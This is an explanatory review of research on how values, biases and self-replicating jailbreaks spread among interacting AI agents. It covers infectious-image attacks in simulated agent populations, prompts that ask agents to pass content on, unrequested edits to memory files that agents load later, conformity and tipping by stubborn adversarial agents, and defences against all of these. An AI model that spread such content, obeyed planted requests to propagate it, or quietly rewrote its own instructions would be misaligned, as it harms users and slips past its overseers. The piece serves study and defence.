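# How value-altering content spreads among interacting AI agents

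## How one AI agent's values can reach another

An AI agent is a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, running in a loop. The model receives instructions and a task and produces an output. Software around it carries out whatever the output calls for, such as running a command or sending a message, and feeds the result back to the model for the next step. Companies and researchers increasingly run agents in groups. The agents divide up a programming project, criticise one another's answers or meet on message boards, and in each case one agent reads what another has written. Through that text, an agent can pick up another's goal, opinion or judgement that some kind of conduct is acceptable.

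### What an agent reads and what it keeps

A model's weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training. Its developer fixes them before release, and ordinary use does not change them. The context, which changes as the model is used, is the text the model reads before it produces its next output. It includes the user's request, earlier turns of the conversation, tool results and any messages from other agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advises engineers to consider everything in the context at any given time and the behaviour it might produce.

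The context begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that usually tell the agent its role and its tools. The context disappears when a session ends, so an agent that must carry on the next day needs a memory file, which it writes in one session and reads in later ones. Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude create, read, update and delete such files in a dedicated directory. Users of the company's coding agent once had to tell it what to save. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the agent now automatically saves what seems relevant, so it can write a note that no person requested.

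In some designs, an agent's memory can also serve as its instructions. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) modelled their experimental agents on OpenClaw, a popular framework for autonomous agents. Each agent has a file named SOUL.md, which the agent can rewrite and the software inserts into the system prompt. A sentence added to that file becomes part of the agent's instructions from the start of the next session.

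A model with fixed weights can behave very differently in different contexts, because its output depends on both the weights and the context. The probability that a model gives answer y to question x in context c can be written p(y | x, c). The weights determine the function p, but changing c still changes the probabilities. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a shift in belief as the change from p(y | x, ∅), where the context is empty, to p(y | x, c). They asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had pairs of models debate for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases, with no change to its weights. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, add a third factor to weights and context, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

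### One message and two agents

Suppose a shop runs an agent A, which sorts complaints, and an agent B, which approves refunds. A's memory file has somehow come to include the view that closing a case fast matters more than getting it right. A sends B a message saying that customers hate waiting more than they hate mistakes, so B should close cases quickly and pass this on. The software places the message in B's context, next to B's system prompt and the open claims. B replies that it agrees and will skip the second check on small refunds. The reply stays in B's context too, so everything B does for the rest of the session builds on text in which it has already agreed. B then writes "Small refunds: speed over checking. Tell other agents." in its memory file before the session ends and the context, including A's message, is cleared.

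On Tuesday the software restarts B with a new context and loads the memory file. The context now includes the note from B's own file, but nothing that shows A ever wrote to B. The note leaves out the reason A gave and any hint of whether that reason was good. B approves a doubtful claim without checking it. When another agent, C, asks how to clear a backlog, B passes on the advice.

B is now a carrier, an agent that has taken up a piece of content and can pass it on (several papers say "infected"). The passage from A to B is one hop. The preference for speed is the payload, which is separate from the request to tell others that makes it spread. For C to receive the advice from B, B had to accept the message, write it down, preserve its meaning in the note, load the note and bring it up with C. If each step had a 0.9 chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of all five succeeding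 would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that content with a chance p of passing at each meeting tends to spread exponentially once agents meet more than 1/p others, which here means at least two. Real steps are neither equally likely nor independent, and an agent may also lose content it has taken up.

The way agents' conversations are summarised for later use deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In the simulations in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026), a model summarises every finished conversation for each participant, and the summary includes an estimate of how the conversation affected that participant's values in the short and long term. The software adds the summary to the prompts of all later conversations. An agent can therefore read that its values have changed, and a wrong estimate could presumably help to change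 them.

### Four routes

The refund story runs on persuasion, but the same preference could have reached B in other ways.

The crudest route is verbatim copying by the memory system. Some groups of agents share a store that keeps incoming text and images unchanged and returns whatever looks relevant to the task. If a sentence from agent A enters that store, the software will eventually paste it into agent B's context. Infectious jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model break its safety rules and to replicate themselves, can spread this way. Papadopoulos and colleagues observe that the architecture does the copying, so no agent has to be persuaded of anything.

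Persuasion by stated reasons requires more of the receiver, because B's model has to process the reasons A gives before B's later output reflects the conclusion. Papadopoulos and colleagues designed their self-spreading ideas to pass between agents through this kind of open communication, though some of their texts also include a request that the new carrier copy them word for word. In those cases, the argument may persuade the agent to adopt the idea, while copying keeps the content intact.

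Conformity means changing an answer towards that of other agents because they hold it. For example, B sees that nine of ten colleagues skip the second check and starts skipping it too, though nobody has given a reason. In practice, the cue often comes with reasons. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studied agents instructed to win over others in a simulated social network. Persuaders built on GPT models relied most on appeals to commitment and on "social proof", the psychologist Robert Cialdini's term for pointing to what others do. Geng and colleagues list five persuasion techniques, including "norms", which includes telling the listener that an attitude is widespread. Norms moved GPT-5's stated position in 62.9 percent of cases, compared with 60.8 percent for appeals to values and 72.7 percent for factual information.

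The last route is through a statistical trace of the author's dispositions, which text can carry without writer or reader noticing. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this in training and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes the usual illustration, in which a researcher tells one model that it loves owls, has it continue lists of random numbers, and trains a second model on the lists. The trait has transferred if the second model becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal than it was before training, and more likely than a control model trained on lists from a model without the instruction. The effect is noisy, and this version worked to a meaningful degree in only one of four models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) extends the question to lineages, which are chains of models where each model's output trains the next.

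The methods described so far all change a model's weights. *Thought Virus* applies the same idea to messages between running agents, whose weights stay fixed. One agent in a network of six was biased by a prompt of unrelated tokens (the fragments of text a model processes). The bias weakened as it spread through the network, but it persisted.

Of the four routes, only persuasion by stated reasons works through argument. If the only reason an agent is given to adopt a value is that many others hold it, the case counts as conformity. This is so even though an appeal to numbers can look like an argument and the agreement of many independent judges is some evidence.

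The routes are harder to tell apart from outside than to define. Geng and colleagues had models read long political texts with the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each survey question blanked out. Grok 4 still shifted in 83.3 to 90 percent of cases after conservative texts. After progressive texts, the figure ranged from 53.4 to 83.3 percent with no steady trend. They conclude that much of the shift came from the text's broader framing rather than from specific information on the topic. That seems plausible, but their method finds sentences that resemble the question, so it could miss relevant arguments that don't.

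### What counts as drift

An expressed value is the value that a test measures from an agent's answers or actions. Measuring it does not establish what the model represents internally. Zhang and colleagues queried each of 106 models 150,000 times and argue that a stable structure of preferences underlies the answers, but they also infer that structure from the answers.

Value drift is a change in an agent's expressed values over a series of interactions. Atif and colleagues gave their agents value profiles from the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, but more than half of the agents did not express their assigned profile even at the start. Because conversation did not cause this mismatch, they measure drift from each agent's own first two conversations instead of from its assigned profile. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses "drift" differently, to mean a model's gradual departure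 from a user's instructions within one conversation, and reports that this departure levels off instead of growing without limit.

Chance variation can also look like drift. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the same questions five times, at a setting meant to keep randomness low. On a subjective task, choosing emoji, more than half of the questions got inconsistent answers. Choosing emoji is quite different from moral judgement, but comparing one answer before an interaction with one after it still proves very little without repeated runs and a comparison group.

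### Three ways of measuring

Most studies begin with a questionnaire. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) takes 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard instrument in psychology, and uses ten yes-or-no questions for each. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers invert the scores on negatively worded questions, so that a high score always means endorsement, and then average the ten scores for each value. An agent whose honesty score falls from 8 to 5 has drifted by three points.

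*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* measures belief without a judge. Its probe offers seven options, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and records the probability p_k that the model gives to each option k. The belief score is the sum of p_k(k − 1)/6, which runs from 0 to 1. A model that splits its probability equally between options 5 and 7 scores 0.83. The score reflects uncertainty that a single chosen option would not show.

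Such probes can detect shifts in view that the agents' messages do not reveal. In the same study, 0.18 percent of the receiving agents' messages announced a reversal of view and 12.4 percent announced a softening. Among agents running on GPT-4o with a single persuader, 53.4 percent moved at least 0.10 towards the persuader's side and ended on it. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first two count messages and the third counts agents, but a monitor that read only the messages would have missed many of the shifts. The judge can make mistakes, and questionnaires can also mislead, because an agent may endorse honesty in the abstract and later file a false report.

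Researchers can inspect an agent's memory files to see what it will carry into its next session. In one of their experiments, Papadopoulos and colleagues warn each agent that its context is about to disappear, give it a last turn to write, and have a judge model score the file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, where the file clearly advocates the planted idea, counts as adoption. They had also tried judging whole transcripts and asking questions afterwards, but found both noisy. The memory-file method works only if the agent writes things down. DeepSeek V3.2 failed to write to memory in one of their conditions, apparently for lack of ability, so a low score there is weak evidence that the agent had not accepted the idea. A high score can also mislead, because an agent may store text that it never acts on.

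The third measure is action. Geng and colleagues give a model a task and a set of tools in which each choice implies a stance. For example, booking a vegan restaurant suggests some sympathy with veganism. They found that a model's statements and behaviour can change at different rates, so answers cannot stand in for actions. After attempts to persuade it with factual information, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7 percent of cases and its behaviour in 43.3 percent. In debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its behaviour more often than its stated position, at 40 percent compared with 24.9 percent. Action is the measure closest to harm, but it covers only what an agent has the chance to do. An agent without access to refunds cannot show that it is careless with them, and one that approves a bad claim may simply have made a mistake.

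### What happens to the group

Suppose six agents each score 8 on some value, and a message pushes one of them down to 2. The group's average falls from 8 to 7. If the average drops to 5 as the agents keep talking, the deviation has grown. If it stays at 7, the deviation has persisted, either because only the first agent remains changed or because that agent recovered while others shifted. If it rises to 7.9, the deviation has nearly disappeared. Liu and colleagues ask whether a small disturbance dissipates or propagates, and they compare runs with and without the disturbance because a group's values may also shift without one. The average alone doesn't show how many agents carry the content, and that number can rise even as the content weakens each time it is passed on.

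Researchers hold four broad views about how a group of agents responds to a change in values. Some expect the change to spread by copying, because each agent that carries the content can pass it to several others before losing it. Others expect majorities to amplify the change, because agents lean towards what most of the others they see already hold, so a small lead can become near-unanimity. A third group expects the unchanged agents to resist the deviant and draw it back. A fourth expects that the same agents may either amplify or correct a change, depending on which agents read each other's output and where in the network the change begins.

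## The view that populations amplify through copying

If content leads each agent that takes it up to pass it on, its author can change a thousand agents by reaching only one, rather than changing each one separately. Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave an early demonstration of this with malicious text prompts that copied themselves from one connected agent to the next, much as a computer virus does.

Correcting the first carrier leaves the copies in place, and every exact copy can spread as well as the original did. Content will spread even through a fairly resistant population as long as carriers convert other agents faster than they lose the content themselves.

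### One image among a million agents

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which simulated populations of up to one million agents. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that reads both images and text and is weak by present standards. Each agent had an invented personality, a record of its last three exchanges and an album of ten images.

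In every round, the software randomly divided the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them. A retrieval program picked an image from the questioner's album, and the questioner asked about it. The answerer replied, and the software added the image to the answerer's album in place of the oldest one. Before the first round, the researchers had planted an altered image. The retrieval program almost always picked it over the others, and an agent that saw it usually produced a particular harmful sentence.

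After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the million agents were affected. The paper's opening illustration shows a single affected agent at the start, but in the million-agent run the researchers put the image into 1,024 albums to save computing time. In populations of 256 and 1,024, they started from one agent, and the image spread throughout those populations too. An attacker who broke into one agent per round would have reached only about an eighth of the 256 agents in 32 rounds.

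More varied conversation slowed the spread a little. At round 16, about 90 percent of 256 agents were producing the sentence when their chats were short and uniform, compared with 81 to 87 percent when they played their roles more fully. Mixing two models in one population did not protect it, but the researchers had fitted the image to both models.

### Carriers gained and carriers lost

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with one equation. Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, b the chance that a carrier converts the agent it questions, and g the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. With N agents, each round has N/2 conversations. A conversation creates a new carrier only if the questioner carries the image (chance c), the answerer does not (chance 1 − c) and the transfer succeeds (chance b). The expected number of new carriers is therefore (N/2)·b·c(1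 − c). Dividing by N and subtracting the carriers that recover gives

dc/dt = b·c(1 − c)/2 − g·c

The factor 1/2 arises because only the questioner can pass the image on, and in any round half of the carriers are answering.

When carriers are rare, 1 − c is close to 1, and the share changes at a rate of b/2 − g. It grows if b is greater than 2g and shrinks if b is smaller. Put another way, a carrier keeps the image for 1/g rounds on average and makes b/2 converts per round, so it makes b/(2g) converts in all. Epidemiologists call this the reproduction number, and it must be above one for an outbreak to occur.

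Growth slows as carriers question other carriers more often. It stops when gains equal losses, at b(1 − c)/2 = g, so the long-run share of carriers is 1 − 2g/b. If b = 0.8 and g = 0.1, each early carrier makes four converts, and the population settles at 75 percent carriers whatever share it started with, though individual agents still recover and catch the image again.

With b = 0.8 and g = 0.4, the image dies out, but slowly, because these values lie exactly on the threshold. If half the population starts as carriers, 10 percent are still carriers after 20 rounds and 2.4 percent after 100. Raising g to 0.5 cuts the share at round 20 to about 2.5 percent. A defence that only just meets the condition could therefore leave carriers in a population for a long time.

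A larger population offers little protection. Content starting with one carrier reaches a given share of N agents in 2/(b − 2g) × (ln N + c) rounds, where c depends on the target share. If every transfer succeeds and no agent recovers (b = 1, g = 0), this takes only about 14 rounds longer with a billion agents than with a million. With b = 0.8 and g = 0.1, the difference is 23 rounds. The same formula suggests that starting the million-agent run from one album instead of 1,024 would have delayed the result by about 14 rounds without preventing it.

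That run was close to the worst case. With b = 1, g = 0 and one carrier in 1,024 at the start, stepping the equation forward one round at a time gives just over 96 percent carriers at round 22. In the simulation, 96.23 percent of agents were affected by then. The match is close, but the simulation had the random pairing and one-way transfer that the equation assumes.

### How long an agent stays a carrier

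In *Agent Smith*, g depends mainly on the size of the album. An album that holds m images drops the altered one after m new images arrive. An agent receives a new image in half the rounds, so it stays a carrier for about 2m rounds. It makes b/2 converts per round, for a total of b·m, which is up to ten with the standard album of ten images and up to two with an album of two.

By this rough calculation, the image would spread even with albums of two, and it did. At round 16, 44 to 56 percent of agents were affected with albums of two, compared with 78 to 90 percent with albums of ten, but the share with albums of two still passed 90 percent at around round 23. The calculation also assumes that new images are clean. Once most agents are carriers, a new image is usually another copy of the spreading image, so albums rarely lose it and g falls towards zero, which makes an outbreak harder to reverse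 late than early.

An agent's memory file has no such queue. A note can stay there until the agent rewrites it or a person or program deletes it, so g depends on how often anyone checks the file and whether they recognise what they find. Repair also has to reach every saved copy.

Good measurements of g for agents in use are hard to find. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects the spread of a self-propagating attack among 40,000 agents, assuming that people or cleaning software restore 5 percent of carriers per cycle. Even for the most resistant model, the projection ends with about 95 percent of agents infected. The 5 percent is a guess, but the assumption that each carrier contacts five others per cycle matters more. With this model, a carrier converts two of those five, so even cleaning every carrier at the end of each cycle would come too late, because each would already have infected two others.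 The condition b ≤ 2g applies to a population in which agents meet in pairs. Agents that post to a group need a much lower b to be safe.

### Cures that spread and cures that stay put

Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that meets their condition. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, proposed a cure that spreads by the same route as the harm. A few defended agents check their own conversations for harmful output. An agent that finds some produces a harmless image that the retrieval program selects over the harmful one, and this image then passes from album to album.

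In a test with 128 agents, four of them defended, 0 to 3 percent were misbehaving at round 50, compared with 94 to 99 percent without the defence. But 84 to 92 percent had misbehaved at least once by round 32, and at the peak 55 to 78 percent were misbehaving at the same time. With sixteen defended agents, the peak fell to about 40 percent. An attacker who studied the cure and released an improved image in round 65 caused a second, much lower wave.

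The population does not meet the condition b ≤ 2g at the start, because the harmful image spreads freely until it reaches a defended agent. Wu and colleagues prove that a different condition is sufficient, namely that the cure converts carriers faster than the harmful image converts cured agents back. As the cure fills the albums, it lowers b and raises g, so the population eventually meets b ≤ 2g. By then most agents have already done some harm, and a later cure won't recover money lost to a bad refund.

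Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, object to a spreading cure because cured agents keep retrieving it and do not return to their earlier variety. Wu and colleagues themselves acknowledge that conversations may become monotonous. The objection is more serious for values, since replacing one contagious opinion with another would not restore the agents' own views.

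Ma and colleagues clean each agent separately. The agent rehearses its upcoming conversations in several invented personas. If the rehearsals keep retrieving the same image and producing similar answers, the software treats the agent as a carrier. It then undoes the latest additions to the album or searches the album by repeatedly halving it until it finds the image. The highest share of agents ever infected fell from over 95 percent to below 5.47 percent, as one would expect if the population stayed below the threshold from early on. But the method relies on carriers becoming repetitive, and an agent whose view of refunds has changed could express that view in many different ways.

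### A bias that no message states

The altered image arrived in each new album intact. *Thought Virus*, by Weckbecker and colleagues, studied a fainter influence that weakens as it passes between agents. The researchers arranged six agents in a line, all running on Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated part of the work with Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model. The first agent's system prompt told it to love a certain three-digit number, and the researchers asked it to spread that enthusiasm. For Qwen, the number also happened to raise the chance of naming a certain animal. For example, 613 made it more likely to name lions.

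Each agent wrote a message to the next one in the line. The researchers then asked every agent for its favourite animal 200 times and averaged the results over 20 conversations. They discarded runs in which a message named the animal, which were fewer than 1 percent. Any preference for lions therefore passed between agents through messages that openly expressed love of a number but never mentioned lions.

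On average across ten such numbers, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as an agent with no system prompt and no conversation, and the sixth named it 3.1 times as often. These multiples overstate the effect, partly because talking about random numbers also made agents name the lion more often. Compared with agents that talked about random numbers, the first agent named the lion 20.2 times as often, the second 6.3 times and the sixth 2.1 times.

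The starting rate must also have been very low, below 0.08 percent, because the most effective number multiplied the first agent's rate by 1,386 and no rate can exceed 100 percent. The sixth agent's rate was 9.4 times the starting rate, so that agent named the lion in less than 1 percent of its answers.

The researchers could still detect a difference from random numbers for six of the ten animals at the fourth agent and for three at the sixth. The results hardly changed when replies also travelled back up the line, so a second pass did not strengthen the bias.

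A test with three agents came closer to measuring changes in values. The researchers picked numbers that raised or lowered the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The average difference in accuracy between the two kinds of number was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. The conversation itself lowered accuracy by more than that. The third agent scored about 74 percent with either kind of number, while the model scored 78.7 percent with a neutral prompt and no conversation. The machine-learning conference ICML lists *Thought Virus* under a title with the phrase "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which fits these results better than "Viral Misalignment", the stronger phrase in another version's title.

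A line of agents cannot show whether carriers would multiply, because each agent reaches only one new agent. The bias mostly weakened with distance along the line. The link between number and animal is also specific to the model, so in a mixed population, an agent on a different model might repeat the number without acquiring the preference. This is weak evidence for amplification, although it does show that a bias can persist through several retellings without any agent stating it.

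### From images to values

In *Agent Smith*, the memory system did the copying, so the image could spread without persuading any agent. For comparison, Gu and colleagues inserted a text into one agent's chat history that was meant to persuade agents to produce and spread the harmful content. It affected none of the 256 agents. This test used one text and one old model, so it reveals little about how persuadable agents are now. The steep curve in the image experiment is not evidence about persuasion either.

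Some weaker versions of the image kept spreading from album to album at a high rate, while the agents carrying them produced the harmful sentence less and less often. Some of these agents produced a near match that the strict count missed. Even so, an item can be in almost every agent's memory and affect what the agents do much less than its spread suggests. A study of values would need separate transmission probabilities for the stored text and the changed judgement.

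The equation's way of counting gains and losses does apply to agents. If agents convert one another at one steady rate and lose the content at another, the balance between the two rates determines whether the content spreads, and a larger population only adds some delay. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) tested an equation of this type on conversations, using alarm among agents in a simulated evacuation shelter. The fit was fair, with a typical error of 7.6 percentage points in the share of alarmed agents, and better than that of a version in which recovered agents become immune. However, no single pair of rates matched both phases of the outbreak. Alarm in an emergency is also quite different from a lasting value.

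Of the equation's assumptions, a constant b is the least likely to hold when content spreads by persuasion. The chance of convincing an agent depends on what it already thinks and what it has been told. In the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues, ideas spread by overt persuasion failed to take hold among agents given an explicit warning about self-propagating ideas. The equation also treats every meeting as independent, but an agent that hears a view from most of its colleagues may give it extra weight, so a majority could bring the rest of the population to its view.

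Retelling changes b as well. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that agents summarise, paraphrase or omit parts of a text when they store it and when they write it out, so the content degrades with every hop. Suppose b starts at 0.8, g is 0.1, and each retelling is a fifth less convincing than the last. The reproduction number starts at four and drops below one at the eighth hop. On average, the outbreak ends after reaching about 800 agents, whether the population has a hundred thousand members or a billion. Imperfect copying would thus keep a large local outbreak from taking over the whole population, unless the agents could restore the message or pass on a saved original.

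The equation also leaves out the possibility of unaffected agents persuading carriers to abandon the content. In *Agent Smith*, a carrier recovers only when its album drops the image. If an unaffected questioner had a chance r of correcting a carrier, the equation would gain a loss term of r·c(1 − c)/2, and the content would spread only if b − r were greater than 2g. With b = 0.8 and g = 0.1, an r of 0.6 would be enough to stop it. Correction would work best at the start of an outbreak, when almost every agent that a carrier meets is unaffected.

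## The view that populations amplify through majorities

Conformity can enlarge a majority even when no agent copies text or states a reason, because each agent that joins makes the majority look larger to the next one.

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) argue from this that agents whose opinions are acceptable when tested one by one can settle as a group on a position that each would reject alone. The group can then keep that position after the influence that pushed it there has gone. A developer who tests each agent separately would find nothing wrong.

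### Fifty agents and a list

The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposed opinions. Most pairs were political, such as gun control and gun rights, and six were matters of taste or habit, such as pizza and pasta. A typical population had 50 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, the software picked one agent at random and showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents, under random names, with the opinion each supported. The prompt asked the agent to reply with the opinion it wanted to support. Its answer then became part of the list that later agents saw.

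The state of the group is a single number, m = (N_A − N_B)/N, where N_A of the N agents support opinion A and N_B support opinion B. It is 1 when all agents support A, −1 when all support B and 0 when the group is evenly split.

With Google's Gemma 3 27B and the pair "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", evenly split groups always moved to self-identification. When 70 percent of the agents started with biological sex classification, some runs still ended at self-identification and others ended at biological sex classification. When 90 percent started there, nearly all runs stayed there. On energy, groups running the same model always returned to renewables, however many agents started out supporting fossil fuels. Groups running the smaller Llama 3.1 8B never got stuck at biological sex classification.

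### The chance of joining a majority

De Marzo and colleagues then measured how likely an agent was to choose opinion A at each value of m. One formula fitted almost all models and pairs well:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 through 0. Adding 1 and halving turns it into a probability. The bias h measures how far the model leans to one side by itself, in the same units as m. An agent with h = 0.2 is undecided when m = −0.2, because its own leaning exactly offsets the 60 to 40 majority for B. The majority pull β sets how steeply the curve rises. At β = 0 the agent ignores the others and answers at random.

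With β = 2 and h = 0.2, the agent has a 69 percent chance of choosing A if the list is evenly split. If 40 percent of the others support A, the chance is 50 percent, so support for A tends to grow. If only 20 percent support A, the chance falls to 17 percent, so support tends to shrink.

When the model has no bias and the population is near an even split, β = 1 gives the same result as each agent copying a randomly chosen peer. A 55 percent majority gets 55 percent of the new answers, so its lead stays the same on average. With β = 2, the same majority gets 60 percent of the new answers, and its lead grows.

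### Two places to come to rest

A group stops changing, on average, when the share of agents supporting A equals the chance that the next agent will choose A. In terms of m, this condition is m = tanh[β(m + h)]. Physicists use the same equation for a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field.

For β = 2 and h = 0.2, the equation has three solutions. At m = 0.98, about 99 percent of the agents hold opinion A, which the model is biased towards. At m = −0.87, only about 6 percent do. Both states are stable, because small departures from them shrink. The third solution, at m = −0.43, is the threshold between them. If more than about 28.5 percent of the agents support A, the group tends to move towards A, and below that share it tends to move towards B.

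A stronger bias pushes the watershed towards the disfavoured state until the two merge and disappear. They merge where the curve just touches the line, which means that its slope there is one, or β(1 − m²) = 1. This gives m = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting that value back into the equation gives the largest bias at which a group can still get stuck on the opinion it disfavours:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh√(1 − 1/β)

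Here artanh is the inverse of tanh, and the condition applies only when β is above 1. The limit is about 0.14 at β = 1.5, 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3. A model with a bias of 0.2 would therefore always recover if its majority pull β were 1.5, but could get stuck if β were 2.

More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60 percent for Google's Gemini model and about 30 percent for OpenAI's. To check the boundary, the researchers ran ten simulations of each of 20 random pairs for each of the nine models, with 95 percent of the agents starting on the disfavoured opinion. Groups inside the boundary mostly kept the disfavoured opinion, and groups outside it recovered. This is good evidence for the theory, because β and h describe the answers of single agents and still predicted what whole groups did.

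The shares are less reliable. The researchers chose the 100 pairs by hand, and several cover nearly the same ground, so the 60 percent figure does not estimate the chance that a group will be vulnerable on a new question. The curve stayed S-shaped across five wordings of the prompt, but β and h shifted enough that a pair could be inside the boundary with one wording and outside it with another.

The same equations imply that a majority reverses most small deviations. Suppose one of 50 agents abandons an opinion that the other 49 still hold and that the model is biased toward. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, that agent has about a 99 percent chance of returning to the majority opinion the next time the software prompts it. On this theory, a change that begins in one agent grows only if the group is already close to the tipping point, or if many agents change at about the same time.

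### How many agents it takes to tip a group

De Marzo and colleagues produced such a push with stubborn agents, which support one opinion whatever the others say. They added 35 stubborn supporters of biological sex classification to 50 regular agents running on Gemma, then later removed the stubborn agents. The regular agents adopted that position and kept it. On energy, even 225 stubborn opponents of renewables had no lasting effect, and the 50 regular agents returned to supporting renewables once the opponents were removed.

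According to the paper, adversarial agents can also succeed in some cases when they make up less than 10 percent. Its illustration uses 35 adversarial agents, which is 70 percent of the number of regular agents, or 41 percent of the combined group. That was probably more than the attack needed, because the same pair also tipped in a separate experiment with at most 30. Still, the gap between the illustration and the 10 percent figure is wide enough to raise the question of when a small number would suffice.

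The paper's equation for the tipping point gives an answer. The regular agents now react to the whole group, including the stubborn members, and the tipping point is the number of stubborn agents at which the current majority stops being stable. Solving the equation for a few values gives these results:

| Majority pull β | Bias of the regular agents | Stubborn agents needed, as a share of regular agents |
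|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | 10% |
| 2 | none | 19% |
| 3 | none | 32% |
| 2 | 0.2 against the stubborn agents | 40% |
| 2 | 0.2 in favour of the stubborn agents | 4% |

A stronger majority pull makes a group harder to tip because it also reinforces the existing majority. By this equation, a minority of less than 10 percent can produce a lasting shift against the model's own leaning only if the bias h is below about 0.06. With a bias that small and a pull weak enough for the attack to work, the model would choose its preferred opinion only about 54 percent of the time in an evenly split group. An attack by so small a minority therefore works on questions where the model barely has a preference, which are the least worrying ones.

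The last two rows describe the same kind of group. Pushing 50 regular agents onto an opinion they disfavour takes about 20 stubborn agents, but bringing them back takes only two or three. The experiments measured tipping in both directions, so some of the lowest thresholds may be for returning a group to the opinion it favours.

Those measurements may also have been taken too soon. The researchers raised or lowered the number of stubborn agents in stages and measured after 50 updates at each stage. If one update means one agent's answer, as elsewhere in the paper, more than a third of the regular agents would have had no chance to respond before each measurement. A group that was slow to change would then look more like one whose state depends on its past. The groups that stayed tipped after the stubborn agents left are better evidence of a lasting effect.

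Opinion in a group can also shift without a sharp tipping point. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) added software that sets how stubborn each agent is. As the committed share of the group rose from 5 to 40 percent, the average opinion of the rest moved smoothly. Because the designers' rule governed how agents revised their beliefs, the experiment provides little evidence about how models behave without it, but it suggests that a designer could build a system without sharp tipping points.

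### What the fifty agents lacked

The agents in the list experiment saw labels but no reasons. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and the software did not tell them which opinion they had supported before. Each agent therefore answered as a newcomer would, and the list was its only source of information about the group's history. An agent with a memory file could find its earlier commitment there, together with the reasons for it. That might help it resist a new majority, or it might make it hold a bad opinion more firmly after the majority has dissolved.

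The commercial models were small and did little or no reasoning. The model labeled Gemini 2.5 Flash in the paper was actually Flash-Lite with reasoning turned off, and the OpenAI model was GPT-5 mini at its minimal reasoning setting. The open models had at most 32 billion parameters. Larger models followed majorities somewhat more strongly than smaller ones in the same family, although the difference was pronounced in only one of the three families. The researchers expect the problem to get worse as models improve, but these comparisons are weak evidence for that, and they don't explain why a single model gives way to its peers.

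In this work, a group is "misaligned" if it settles against the model's own leaning, whatever that leaning is. A group of agents that prefers pasta but settles on pizza would count, and so would one that abandons a harmful opinion for a decent one. The bias h comes from answers that agents gave with a list of peers in view, so it does not directly measure what an agent would say alone.

### Majority pull or shared bias

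If copies of one model each lean the same way, they will mostly agree even if none pays attention to the others, so their agreement need not come from conformity. To separate shared leanings from conformity, De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, used three small models to run agents arranged on a grid, showed each agent the yes or no states of its four neighbours, and asked which state it would like to have.

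Bias outweighed the influence of neighbours in all three models. Conformity was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature (temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words). Even there, the fitted values imply that an agent whose four neighbours all answered "no" would answer "yes" about 94 percent of the time. A group of such agents therefore cannot get stuck on "no". But the question had no content, so the bias was largely a preference for the word "yes", and a real moral question could produce a different balance between bias and conformity.

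Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found that the model's own tendencies similarly dominated exchanges about facts. Eight small models stated how probable a claim was, read a peer's estimate and revised their own. Sometimes they moved beyond the peer's estimate or away from it, which averaging opinions could not produce. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, populations of four of the eight models became confident in false claims.

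The mechanism there is a small drift in each exchange. If the average estimate rises by 0.01 per round, a group that starts at 0.3 will be near certainty after 70 rounds, and one that starts at 0.5 will get there after 50. The starting opinions affect only how long it takes. De Marzo and colleagues, by contrast, found that the starting majority decided the result in many cases. The models may partly explain the difference, since the smaller ones in their study also had a weaker tendency to follow the majority.

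Experiments with debating agents give the majority view better support. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026), agents first answered alone, then saw one another's choices and answered again for several rounds. Okawa tested 11 models on tasks with no right answer, such as choosing between the symbols O and I or assigning jobs to Jane or John. A version of the tanh formula matched the results closely. At low temperature, a weak individual bias became an almost unanimous one within a few rounds, while groups at high temperature stayed divided.

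De Marzo and colleagues saw little effect of temperature, but they tried only values from 0.1 to 0.5, the range in which Okawa's groups got stuck early in a biased consensus. The two findings are therefore compatible. Higher temperatures might well let the stuck groups move away from their consensus, but make each answer less reliable.

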